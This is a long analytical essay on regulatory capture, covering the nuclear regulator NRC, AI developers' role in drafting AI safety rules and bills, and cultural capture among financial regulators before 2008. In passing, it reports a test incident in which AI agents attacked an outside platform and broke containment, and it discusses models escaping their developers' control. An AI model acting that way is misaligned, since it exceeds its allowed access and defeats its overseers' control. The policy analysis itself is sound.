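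Meserve was right that the officials who agreed to the delay should not be blamed for corrosion they did not know about. But the missing records seriously weaken his defence, because they should have shown how a plan that failed at least four safety principles became acceptable. The inspector general also accused the NRC of demanding absolute proof of danger before shutting a plant. The commissioners denied this, but in 28 years the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to close. That was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which it shut after finding operators asleep in the control room.

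The NRC had missed the corrosion for years before it agreed to the delay. In 2000 its resident inspector saw a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid but did not realise what it meant. Boric acid was also clogging the plant's air filters. Throughout this period the agency rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" and so inspected the plant less often. France had already introduced thorough nozzle inspections, and Japan had replaced the lids it considered most at risk.

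In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC while arguing for the delay. As in the Boeing case, officials had relied on a company that misled them.

### An agency accused of too much caution

Many supporters of nuclear power think the NRC has done far more harm by being too strict. According to President Trump's 2025 executive order on the agency, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two of the reactors authorised since then have begun commercial operation.

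Applying for a licence can be expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing an application to certify its first design, more than the total funds of the imagined AI entrant in the earlier example. It applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC did not finish certifying the design until January 2023. The NRC has also acknowledged that contested hearings, in which opponents challenge an application, often took years, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026).

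Officials have an incentive to be too careful. If an official approves a reactor that later melts down, investigators will read everything she wrote about it. If she delays a safe reactor for three years, a coal plant may run in its place, but no one will investigate her role in the deaths from its pollution. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours of electricity a year. If coal power kills ten people per terawatt-hour, each year of delay would lead to about 80 deaths, which could be more than the review prevented.

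The NRC was not the only reason companies stopped building reactors. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978, partly because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. Cheap natural gas later made nuclear power less attractive. The two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received their licences in 2012 but opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. NuScale's first planned plant was cancelled in 2023, after the NRC had certified the design, because the plant's expected cost had risen and too few utilities wanted the power. NRC requirements add to construction costs, so licensing may also explain some of these problems, but it is hard to say how much.

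### Did slow licensing protect anyone?

Established companies gained some advantages. The NRC was granting 20-year extensions to old plants when hardly anyone was building new ones. Its rules also assumed large reactors cooled by ordinary water, so a start-up with a different design had to ask for exemptions or wait for new rules. A company that already had an approved design could avoid much of this work.

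The companies that owned old nuclear plants were also the most likely to build new ones. When they couldn't, gas and coal plants supplied much of the electricity instead, and cheap gas later helped force some existing nuclear plants to close. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept fares high by excluding new airlines, but the NRC could not keep gas companies out of the electricity market. The Nuclear Energy Institute campaigned for faster licensing, which it would have been unlikely to do if its members had relied on slow licensing to protect them from competition.

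AI developers would have even less reason to want slow reviews. A nuclear plant can run for 40 years on its first licence, but a leading AI model may fall behind its rivals within months, so its developer would soon need another licence.

### The overhaul since 2024

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act to speed up the licensing of new kinds of reactor. The Act lowered some fees and required the NRC to add efficiency to its mission statement. In January 2025 the NRC adopted a new statement that includes "enabling" nuclear technology as part of its role. This restores a little of the promotional role that Congress took from nuclear safety officials in 1974, although the NRC must still put safety first.

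President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which set an 18-month limit both for decisions on new reactors and for the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations. According to the White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the agency would rewrite them with help from its team from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. Three weeks later Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman, without accusing him of misconduct. Hanson said the dismissal was illegal. It increased the president's control over the agency, but is not in itself evidence of industry influence.

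The NRC said in March 2026 that it would meet the order's deadline of 23 November. By September its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The biggest proposal, which the NRC published in the summer, is 553 pages long and covers both existing and new plants.

The agency has finished some of the rules, including one from October that lets applicants for commercial licences use test data and analysis from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has already authorised. The Energy Department inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, so the NRC will now rely partly on a promoter's evidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists opposed the rule, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC replied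 that it would still do its own reviews and had not lowered its safety standards.

The NRC may struggle to review applications well. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced people and replacing them with "interns and fellows". The White House wants to cut nearly 200 more jobs. If the NRC has to review applications faster with fewer experts, it will probably depend more on what applicants tell it. The NRC has also proposed letting applicants do more of the work on their own environmental reviews, according to National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Reform Would Reshape NEPA Review* (2026).

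A rule published on 17 November would reduce the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose outside experts have reviewed reactor safety since the 1950s. The committee would no longer automatically review licence renewals, and would lose its power to recommend new rules and get an answer within 90 days. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the NRC expects this to save less than $400,000 a year. Preventing even one serious mistake in a century could easily be worth more than that. The committee's chairman supports the change, however, and the NRC could still ask it for extra reviews.

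The NRC's new rule on contested hearings helps applicants by setting deadlines of 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on the case. But according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the agency dropped two proposals that would have made it harder for opponents to take part, including limits on representation by non-lawyers.

### Which claims pass the three-part test?

Established companies wanted faster licensing, and there is little evidence that they caused the NRC's delays, so the claim that the NRC was protecting them by being slow is not supported.

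The industry's involvement in endorsed guidance is obvious, because NEI writes the documents and wants the NRC to accept them. It is much harder to show that policy moved away from the public interest. Critics would have to compare many NEI guidelines with the ones NRC staff would have written themselves, and some of NEI's might turn out to be better.

Davis-Besse comes closest to passing the test for capture. The plant's operating rules banned leaks from the reactor, which provides a clear standard, and the NRC abandoned an order that would have enforced it sooner. FirstEnergy lobbied for the delay and made false statements to get it. This was information capture whether or not the inspector general was right about the role of money, but it involved only one decision and doesn't establish a pattern.

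The NRC's retreat from close oversight in the late 1990s might supply the missing pattern. It lasted several years, suited the industry, and probably helped the corrosion go unnoticed. But the industry may not have caused the retreat. Senator Domenici believed in nuclear power and might have made his threat without the industry's encouragement. To prove capture, critics would need evidence that companies pressed for the threat or for the particular cuts that followed.

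The recent overhaul of the NRC's rules can't yet be called capture. Many companies wanted it, but so did the president and large majorities in Congress, and nobody knows whether the new rules will make reactors less safe. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit that supports nuclear power, has asked the NRC to publish its staff's advice to the commissioners and the commissioners' voting records. *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* also asks the agency to explain the role of the steering committee that oversees the rewriting. The records would help outsiders see whether commissioners had overruled their own experts and, if so, whether a company had asked them to.

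## Rules for AI drafted by AI developers

The Nuclear Energy Institute fills in the details of rules that the NRC has already adopted. In AI regulation, companies have often written their own safety policies first, and legislators have then made them binding. Developers have also helped shape a European code, written a bill for Congress and proposed a regulator that they would partly govern. Their drafts may contain knowledge that officials lack, but officials need enough understanding to recognise a bad draft and the power to reject it.

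### Company frameworks in California law

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first well-known policy that named dangerous abilities the company would test its models for and safeguards it would add if a model had them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within nine months. These promises were voluntary until California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 requires large developers to write a "frontier AI framework", publish it and follow it. A developer must describe how it sets the thresholds for dangerous abilities, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it protects the model from theft. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* lists other duties in the bill, including reporting safety incidents within 15 days and sharing internal risk assessments confidentially. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure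 more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it lets each developer decide how likely such a disaster must be before the developer has to act.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, but cannot object that the framework is too weak. Suppose an imaginary developer, Alder, promises not to release any model that completes more than half of a set of hacking tasks. Releasing a model that completes 60% would break the law, unless Alder first raised its limit to 70%. To do that, it would only have to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

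A developer can also write a framework so vague that nobody can prove a breach. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement covered only models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and acknowledged that its own wording was ambiguous. A court could still reject OpenAI's interpretation, but a more specific requirement would have been easier to enforce.

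Competition for staff might discourage weak frameworks. Amodei tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. He thinks this has led rivals to copy the practice, although he gives no figures. This pressure depends on recruits knowing what each company does, which SB 53 makes easier to find out. It probably has little effect on dull but important details, such as how many times a company repeats a test.

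California's legislators had a good reason to rely on the companies' policies, because a test written into a statute in 2025 might have been useless a year later. This is a reason to have developers propose thresholds, but not to deny officials the power to refuse them.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and leaves most of the details to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting and took comments from more than 1,000 participants. A developer can sign the code and use it to show that it complies with the Act, or show this another way.

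The drafters published three versions of the code between November 2024 and March 2025, but did not give everyone the same chance to discuss them. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters, while other participants often had to submit questions online and vote for the ones they wanted answered. After March, the drafters published nothing until the final code on 10 July. The Future Society, a non-profit that had taken part, said that a few of the largest American developers saw later drafts that other participants did not, and that the code became weaker as a result.

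The clearest change was to the list of risks a developer must assess. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination. The March draft cut the list to four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. It made most of the others optional. After civil society groups protested, the final code kept the four but required developers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Developers seem to have won part of this argument, but some safety researchers also wanted the code to concentrate on catastrophes.

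The final code differs from what the developers would have written alone. It generally requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. However, the developer chooses how much risk it will accept. It can also send officials its full safety report as late as the day of release, or in some cases up to 15 working days afterwards, which is too late for them to use it to prevent the release.

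The European Commission could have written binding rules itself if the drafters had missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 or if officials had found the code inadequate. This power gave developers a reason to accept a code they disliked. But the final text arrived only 23 days before the deadline, which left officials little time to write a replacement. The Commission approved the code on 1 August.

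### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, found that the company's name appeared nowhere in the bill's 37 pages. But CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the bill contained the proposals in Anthropic's "Advanced AI Framework" of June. One of the bill's provisional titles was the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation, Governance, and Incident Safety (AEGIS) Act. The draft was unfinished, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank.

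The main provisions were:

- The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and also used a test of $500 million in revenue.
- Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers and their models every 180 days. Developers could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.
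- The Commerce Department could ask a federal court in Washington to suspend a model for an initial 45 days.
- The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- No other federal agency could suspend a model. States would lose the power to make their own rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

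The government could not use the bill to suspend a model that seemed likely to kill 40 people. But Mother Jones exaggerates when it says the government would be unable to regulate a model that might kill only a few people, or one that helped criminals commit fraud. The disclosure and evaluation duties would still apply, and victims could still sue.

The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. It would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. A judge would presumably do so anyway, since the department's case would be almost entirely about that harm, but the wording would give the developer's lawyers an extra argument.

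### The criticism and Anthropic's reply

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, called the bill "astonishingly bad". Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought passing it would leave the public less protected than existing law does. His main objection was that the bill seemed to stop states and their courts from suspending a dangerous model, while making it very hard for the federal government to do so. Mowshowitz collected these comments in his newsletter, thezvi. He had not yet read the full text, but argued that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it feared the government failing to enforce them against everyone.

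States were already using the power that worried Calvin. Eight states that were suing OpenAI had asked a court to stop the company from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. The draft might have prevented them from making that request, which the court might have denied anyway.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI was kinder to the bill, calling it "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than other leading developers had. He thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly because it gave officials almost no power to write rules and made emergency suspensions harder. He pointed out that those are also the powers a president could most easily abuse against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

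Fear of a hostile president explains the court order fairly well, but it doesn't explain why evaluators would certify themselves. Bullock himself thought that without government licences, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Fear of a hostile president also does little to explain why states should lose powers, since a state law would be one of the few protections left if a president favoured the developers.

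Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, compared the bill with Anthropic's own June framework. In that framework, the company opposed overriding state laws unless the federal system at least matched the framework's strongest measures. Bores found the bill weaker than the framework, and in some places weaker than existing state laws. His comparison avoids much of the usual argument about what the public interest requires. It is evidence that Anthropic asked for less than it had recently thought necessary, but it is not evidence of capture, because Congress never adopted the bill.

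Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered within days of the leak. His reply, which thezvi reproduces, makes four main points:

- Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws. In particular, it would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model.
- A court should apply a meaningful standard before halting a model, but the standard shouldn't be so high that officials could never meet it.
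- The thresholds came from California law, and it was probably time to reconsider them.
- The company was working on requirements for evaluators, and on ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient ones.

The first promise is limited, because a state could require Alder to install an off switch and still have no power to order Alder to use it. Cimino also said the bill would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. That is hard to reconcile with a ban on suspension by any other agency, so the courts might have had to decide which provision prevailed.

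Some of the criticism was also too harsh. Mowshowitz complained that the thresholds would have exempted the July incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But according to Cimino, the draft required a report whenever a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems, which is roughly what those agents did. Hashim, who was otherwise scathing, praised the draft's provisions on containment failures, company security and AI that automates AI research.

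Those provisions deal with problems that developers see before almost anyone else, so Anthropic's knowledge probably improved them. The disputed provisions had little to do with technical knowledge; a lawyer can judge whether a court should defer to an agency, or whether a federal law should override California's, without knowing how Claude works. Critics could find the weaknesses within days because the text was public and they could compare it with the FRONTIER Act. They would have found it much harder to judge a technical appendix on, for example, how many attempts a model gets at each hacking task.

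By 30 November Anthropic's position had moved further. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei now wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and to require private testers to have a licence. The backlash or the election may have changed his mind. By then, Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, and Trahan had announced a similar change to the FRONTIER Act's treatment of state laws. Amodei published principles rather than a new bill, and many of the draft's faults were in its wording.

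### What developers spend on lobbying

Specialist AI companies have quickly increased their spending on federal lobbying from a low base. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and that it spent at least $90,000 in California over the past year to support data-centre construction. Meta reported more than $24 million of federal lobbying in 2024, but that covered its whole business, including social media.

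Developers have spent more on elections. Meta put $65 million into its AI campaign for the 2026 midterms, then withdrew $25 million of it, according to a report that Mowshowitz quotes.

These figures are a poor guide to who writes the rules. A lawyer could draft a 37-page bill in a few weeks for much less than a television campaign costs, and if a busy congressional office used it as a starting point, the draft might influence the law more than millions of dollars of advertising. Lobbying disclosures show how much a company spent and which subjects it raised, but not which sentences it wrote. The AEGIS draft became public only because somebody leaked it. Legislators could learn more by requiring offices to publish any draft text that a company gives them.

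### A FINRA for AI

Some developers would rather write rules through a permanent institution. In June 2026 Google proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator that the SEC supervises. In July Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body, also modelled on FINRA, and told Axios he wanted it running before the end of the year. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version that would report to the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing it.

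No self-regulatory organization with rules binding every AI developer existed in early December, and creating one would need a statute. In September, President Trump and six technology companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on voluntary commitments, including internal controls and outside auditors. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has warned that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

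*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out the most detailed design. It would require any American company with a model trained with at least 10^26 operations to join a self-regulatory organization (SRO). The SRO's technical staff, including some experts on loan from the developers, would draft the rules. The rules would need approval from the SRO's board and from a government supervisor built from part of CAISI.

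Thomas would have the members elect the board's industry governors instead of giving each company a seat. Independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, so industry governors voting together still need two public governors for a majority.

His rule for choosing independent governors weakens this protection, because a candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. On a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could therefore block anyone they thought too strict. They couldn't impose their own candidate, but by leaving three independent seats empty they could give industry a majority of ten to nine. Legislators could prevent this by letting independent governors stay until someone replaced them, or by letting the supervisor fill any seat left empty for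 a few months.

Thomas's strongest safeguard is outside the board: the supervisor could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the SRO's answer was inadequate. He expects that without such pressure, an SRO would write just enough rules to satisfy the statute. The companies would have a good reason to write a serious rule, because they would prefer their own version to the government's. But the threat would work only if the supervisor knew enough to write a competent rule. If the developers knew that CAISI couldn't write one, they could safely submit a weak draft.

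The money would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If those sales came to $300 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $300 million, enough to pay 300 engineers the $1 million a year that Thomas thinks each would cost. No developer could punish the SRO by withholding a fee. But some companies paying the levy would also be developers, such as Google, which sells computing power and builds frontier models. Thomas would set upper and lower limits on the levy in the statute, which would make it harder for such companies to underfund the SRO.

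Companies without a vote might face a greater risk. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without helping to write them, and cloud companies could not offer a foreign closed model until the SRO had certified it. The leading American developers would help govern the body that decided whether some of their competitors could enter the market. Thomas assigns open-weight models to the government supervisor instead, which avoids part of this conflict of interest.

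### The missing prices on Nasdaq

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), shows how a self-regulator can fail. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar, so a dealer could buy a share at $20, sell it at $20⅛, and keep 12.5 cents. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as ⅛ or ⅜, for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares would lose at least $250 to the dealers, instead of as little as $125.

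The NASD was supposed to police these dealers, but they had great influence over it. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police them and made it promise to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits. The NASD also separated regulation from running the market and gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board. FINRA inherited that approach when it took over in 2007.

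This history weakens Thomas's argument that members will want strict enforcement against their rivals because each rule costs some companies more than others. He may be right when one developer has weaker security than the rest. But all the Nasdaq dealers gained from wide gaps between buying and selling prices, so they had little reason to report each other. The leading AI developers would likewise all gain from shorter reviews and higher risk thresholds.

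A government regulator might not have done better. FINRA and the SEC both received warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud years before it collapsed in 2009, and neither acted on them properly. FINRA also has advantages that an AI body would lack. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and reserves separate board seats for small, medium-sized and large ones, so a handful of companies can't easily control the industry's board seats. A frontier AI body might have five or six members, and three of them could win most of the elected seats.

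Nguyen and colleagues worry that even a board with an independent majority can undergo "composition drift" as its public members acquire new conflicts of interest. They also doubt that the public would trust a body that tested only for the dangers that companies and security agencies fear, so it would need to address privacy and jobs too.

Their solution is to divide the work. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools and lend engineers to build them. Research institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Developers could then contribute much of what they know about testing a model without deciding what counts as a pass. Someone would still have to supply the outside money every year. If Congress did, the developers could lobby to cut it, as the nuclear industry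 had reason to do with the NRC's budget.

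## Shared beliefs: financial regulators before 2008

Taking the developers' votes and money out of rule-making would not stop officials from sharing the developers' beliefs. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, several economists and lawyers argued that American regulators had favoured the banks largely because the regulators had adopted bankers' view of the world. This could explain why many officials seem to have been honest but badly wrong, though it is very hard to prove.

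### Identity, status and relationships

The law professor James Kwak calls this kind of influence cultural capture. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes three channels through which it works:

- Identity: regulators are more likely to agree with people they see as members of their own group.
- Status: regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they look up to.
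- Relationships: regulators are more likely to side with people they know socially or meet often.

All three could influence an official in a single meeting with a bank's lawyer. The official might have gone to the same law school as the lawyer, might earn a fraction of her salary, and might see her every week at their children's school.

Laboratory and workplace studies offer general support for each channel. People give more money to members of their own group even when an experimenter forms the groups at random. They make better offers to players who have won a meaningless star. A supermarket cashier's speed depends on the speed of colleagues who can see that cashier, but only if they often share shifts. None of these studies involved regulators, so they make cultural capture plausible without showing how much it matters.

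Kwak argues that all three channels favoured the banks before 2008. Finance was so fashionable that it attracted 40% of the Princeton students who went straight into work. No federal agency existed mainly to protect banks' customers, so people who wanted to do that rarely became bank regulators. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer agency visited a large financial company. One of the company's existing regulators was also there, and said "No, I'm one of you" to an executive who had mistaken the regulator for a visitor.

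Cultural capture can produce the same decision as corruption, persuasion or ideology. Suppose a bank wants permission to use its own estimate of how much it could lose. An official might agree because the bank has hinted at a job, because she has checked the estimate, or because she has believed since university that markets regulate themselves. Under cultural capture, she might agree because the bankers are impressive people whose respect she wants. A better job offer from elsewhere could change the corrupt official's mind, and new evidence could change the persuaded one's. Kwak thinks neither would have much effect on a culturally captured official, because she wouldn't recognise why she held her view.

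Ideology is the hardest of these to separate, and Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, called this the hard part of writing his paper. An independent ideologue would hold the same view even if she had never met a banker, but many people get their ideology from those around them. In *13 Bankers* (2010), Kwak and the economist Simon Johnson argued that belief in the benefits of unrestricted finance had become "cultural capital", adopted partly for its prestige.

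### Buiter's charge against the Federal Reserve

The economist Willem Buiter made a similar charge in August 2008, just before the worst of the crisis. In *Central banks and financial crises* (Buiter, 2008), he accused the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, of "cognitive regulatory capture", by which he meant that its officials had absorbed Wall Street's aims and fears "as if by osmosis". His main evidence was that the Fed cut interest rates too eagerly when share prices fell. On 22 January 2008 it announced an emergency cut of 0.75 percentage points after European stock markets dropped. Part of that drop may have come from a French bank selling off a rogue trader's positions, so Buiter thought the Fed had responded to market fear rather than to economic news.

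Later events weakened this example. Economists determined that the United States was already in recession, and by December the Fed had cut rates almost to zero. Wall Street wanted lower rates for its own benefit, but it was right that the economy was in serious trouble. Officials may agree with an industry because the industry is correct.

Buiter had a better case against the terms of the Fed's rescues. When JPMorgan bought the failing investment bank Bear Stearns, Bear's shareholders received $10 a share. The Fed lent $29 billion against Bear's worst assets, and JPMorgan would absorb only the first $1 billion of losses on them. The Fed eventually got its money back with interest, but it had taken a large risk without first wiping out the shareholders. But Buiter inferred the officials' state of mind from their decisions. Officials who feared a wider collapse, and had one weekend to prevent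 it, might have accepted the same terms without any sympathy for bankers.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw savings banks, known as thrifts, and was funded by the fees they paid. Washington Mutual alone provided 12 to 15% of the agency's revenue, according to a Senate investigation. A thrift that disliked its treatment could convert to a bank and pay a different regulator. In an internal email, the OTS director called Washington Mutual's chief executive his "largest constituent", a word officials normally use for people they represent.

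In 2007 Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, turned its bank into a thrift, which put it under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) reports that one of its previous regulators had begun to look harder at its property appraisals, and another had criticised loans that let borrowers pay less than the interest due. In May 2008 an OTS regional director let IndyMac, a struggling California thrift, count $18 million from its parent company as if the money had arrived in March. This kept IndyMac in the top category for capital and spared it some restrictions. IndyMac failed in July, costing the federal deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion.

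Dependence on fees explains most of this without appealing to culture. It explains the IndyMac case less well, because a thrift so close to failure would not be paying fees for long. The regional director may have wanted to avoid a collapse in his own region, or hoped that the thrift would recover.

The agency's leaders also seem to have believed in what they were doing. In 2003 its director, James Gilleran, posed for photographers with a chainsaw over a stack of banking regulations, beside bank lobbyists holding garden shears. An official knowingly trading leniency for fees would probably have been less public about it. Most likely the belief and the fees supported each other, since Kwak points out that people tend to adopt beliefs that make them comfortable with what already suits them.

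### The SEC and the banks' own models

In April 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offered to let the largest investment banks' brokerage businesses use the banks' own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed as protection against losses. In exchange, the SEC could supervise the parent companies, over which it otherwise had little authority. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined the programme. By late September 2008 Lehman was bankrupt, commercial banks had agreed to take over Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch, and the other two had put themselves under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The SEC's chairman then closed the programme.

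It is doubtful that the 2004 decision let the banks borrow far more against each dollar of their own capital, as critics often claim. The old limit applied to the brokerage businesses rather than the whole companies, and some of the companies had borrowed more heavily in 1998 than in 2006. The SEC's failure to use its new powers is better documented. Its inspector general found that staff knew about Bear Stearns's heavy borrowing and its concentration in mortgage securities, but did not make the bank reduce either.

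Kwak suggests that officials trusted the banks' models in large part because of the status of the people who supported them. The international rule for commercial banks treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. Famous economists, including Nobel Prize winners, supported the new methods, and a regulator who couldn't follow the mathematics might have preferred them for that reason. Deferring to leading experts is often sensible, so this would be cultural capture only if officials would have rejected the same model from less admired people.

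Critics of modern finance had status too. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned at the Fed's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. A vice-chairman of the Fed and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and the Fed's policy did not change. Few people there could have doubted Rajan's qualifications, so the status of those who favoured liberalisation cannot fully explain why they won.

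The SEC's legal position is another explanation. The programme was voluntary, so a bank could have left if the SEC asked for too much. But leaving would have been awkward, because European law required the banks to have a supervisor for the whole company. The SEC therefore had more power to make demands than its formal authority suggests.

### Greenspan and the unused mortgage powers

The Fed had stronger powers over mortgages. The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 let it prohibit unfair and deceptive mortgage lending. It made little use of this power until July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. It also declined for years to examine how mortgage companies owned by bank groups treated their customers. Edward Gramlich, a Fed governor, privately suggested such examinations around 2000. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, opposed them because he thought they would take a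 huge effort and might reduce lending to people with poor credit records.

Congress had given the Fed the authority to write stricter rules, so legal limits can't explain its failure to write them. Competition between regulators can't explain it either, because the rules would have applied to mortgage lenders of every kind, and Countrywide could not have escaped them by becoming a thrift.

Greenspan told a House committee on 23 October 2008 that he was in "a state of shocked disbelief" that lenders' self-interest had not led them to protect their own shareholders. He admitted that he had found "a flaw" in his view of how the world worked. This is good evidence that he had sincerely trusted the lenders. He had held a similar belief long before he was a regulator, arguing in a 1963 essay for the novelist Ayn Rand's newsletter that companies' concern for their reputations protected consumers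 better than government rules did.

Greenspan later advised financial companies and sat on the board of J.P. Morgan, which may have strengthened this belief. But he already held it 24 years before President Reagan made him chairman of the Fed, so his contact with bankers as chairman did not create it. His case fits independent ideology better than cultural capture. An industry that wants a lenient regulator may not need to change anyone's mind if the president who appoints the regulator already agrees with it.

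### Examiners at the New York Fed

More direct evidence of cultural capture comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest banks on Wall Street. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the coming crisis. Beim interviewed about two dozen employees. Several thought supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, and so had looked less aggressively for problems and been slow to insist on solutions. One said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

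These witnesses described what happened to colleagues after they began working closely with a bank, which neither Buiter nor Kwak had been able to observe. But the witnesses were speaking after a disaster, when culture was a convenient thing to blame. They also said that employees were afraid to contradict their bosses and that the search for consensus diluted criticism, which could happen even in an agency whose staff never met a banker.

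Some of it seems to have persisted after Beim's report. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2014, a senator complained that it was "back to business as usual" at the New York Fed. Carmen Segarra, a former examiner, had secretly recorded meetings about Goldman Sachs, including one in which a senior official called a transaction "legal but shady". She said the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to soften a finding, but the New York Fed denied this.

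### When two examiners visit the same bank

Routine bank examinations provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory. A 2014 study by Agarwal and colleagues used a rule under which federal and state examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Normally, a lenient regulator might attract weak banks, which would make its ratings hard to compare with another regulator's. Here, neither the bank nor the examiners chose whose turn it was, so a consistent difference in ratings at the same banks had to come from the regulators.

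Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). In the 2013 version, which covers examinations from 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners made the other 38%. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal examiners' decisions. The two groups differed most in rating a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgement.

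Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital when federal examiners were in charge. State examiners' leniency may have contributed to bank failures, which were more common in states with larger gaps between federal and state ratings. A bank whose gap had been one standard deviation wider than usual was 40% more likely to become a problem bank later. This doesn't prove that leniency caused the trouble, since something else about the bank could explain both.

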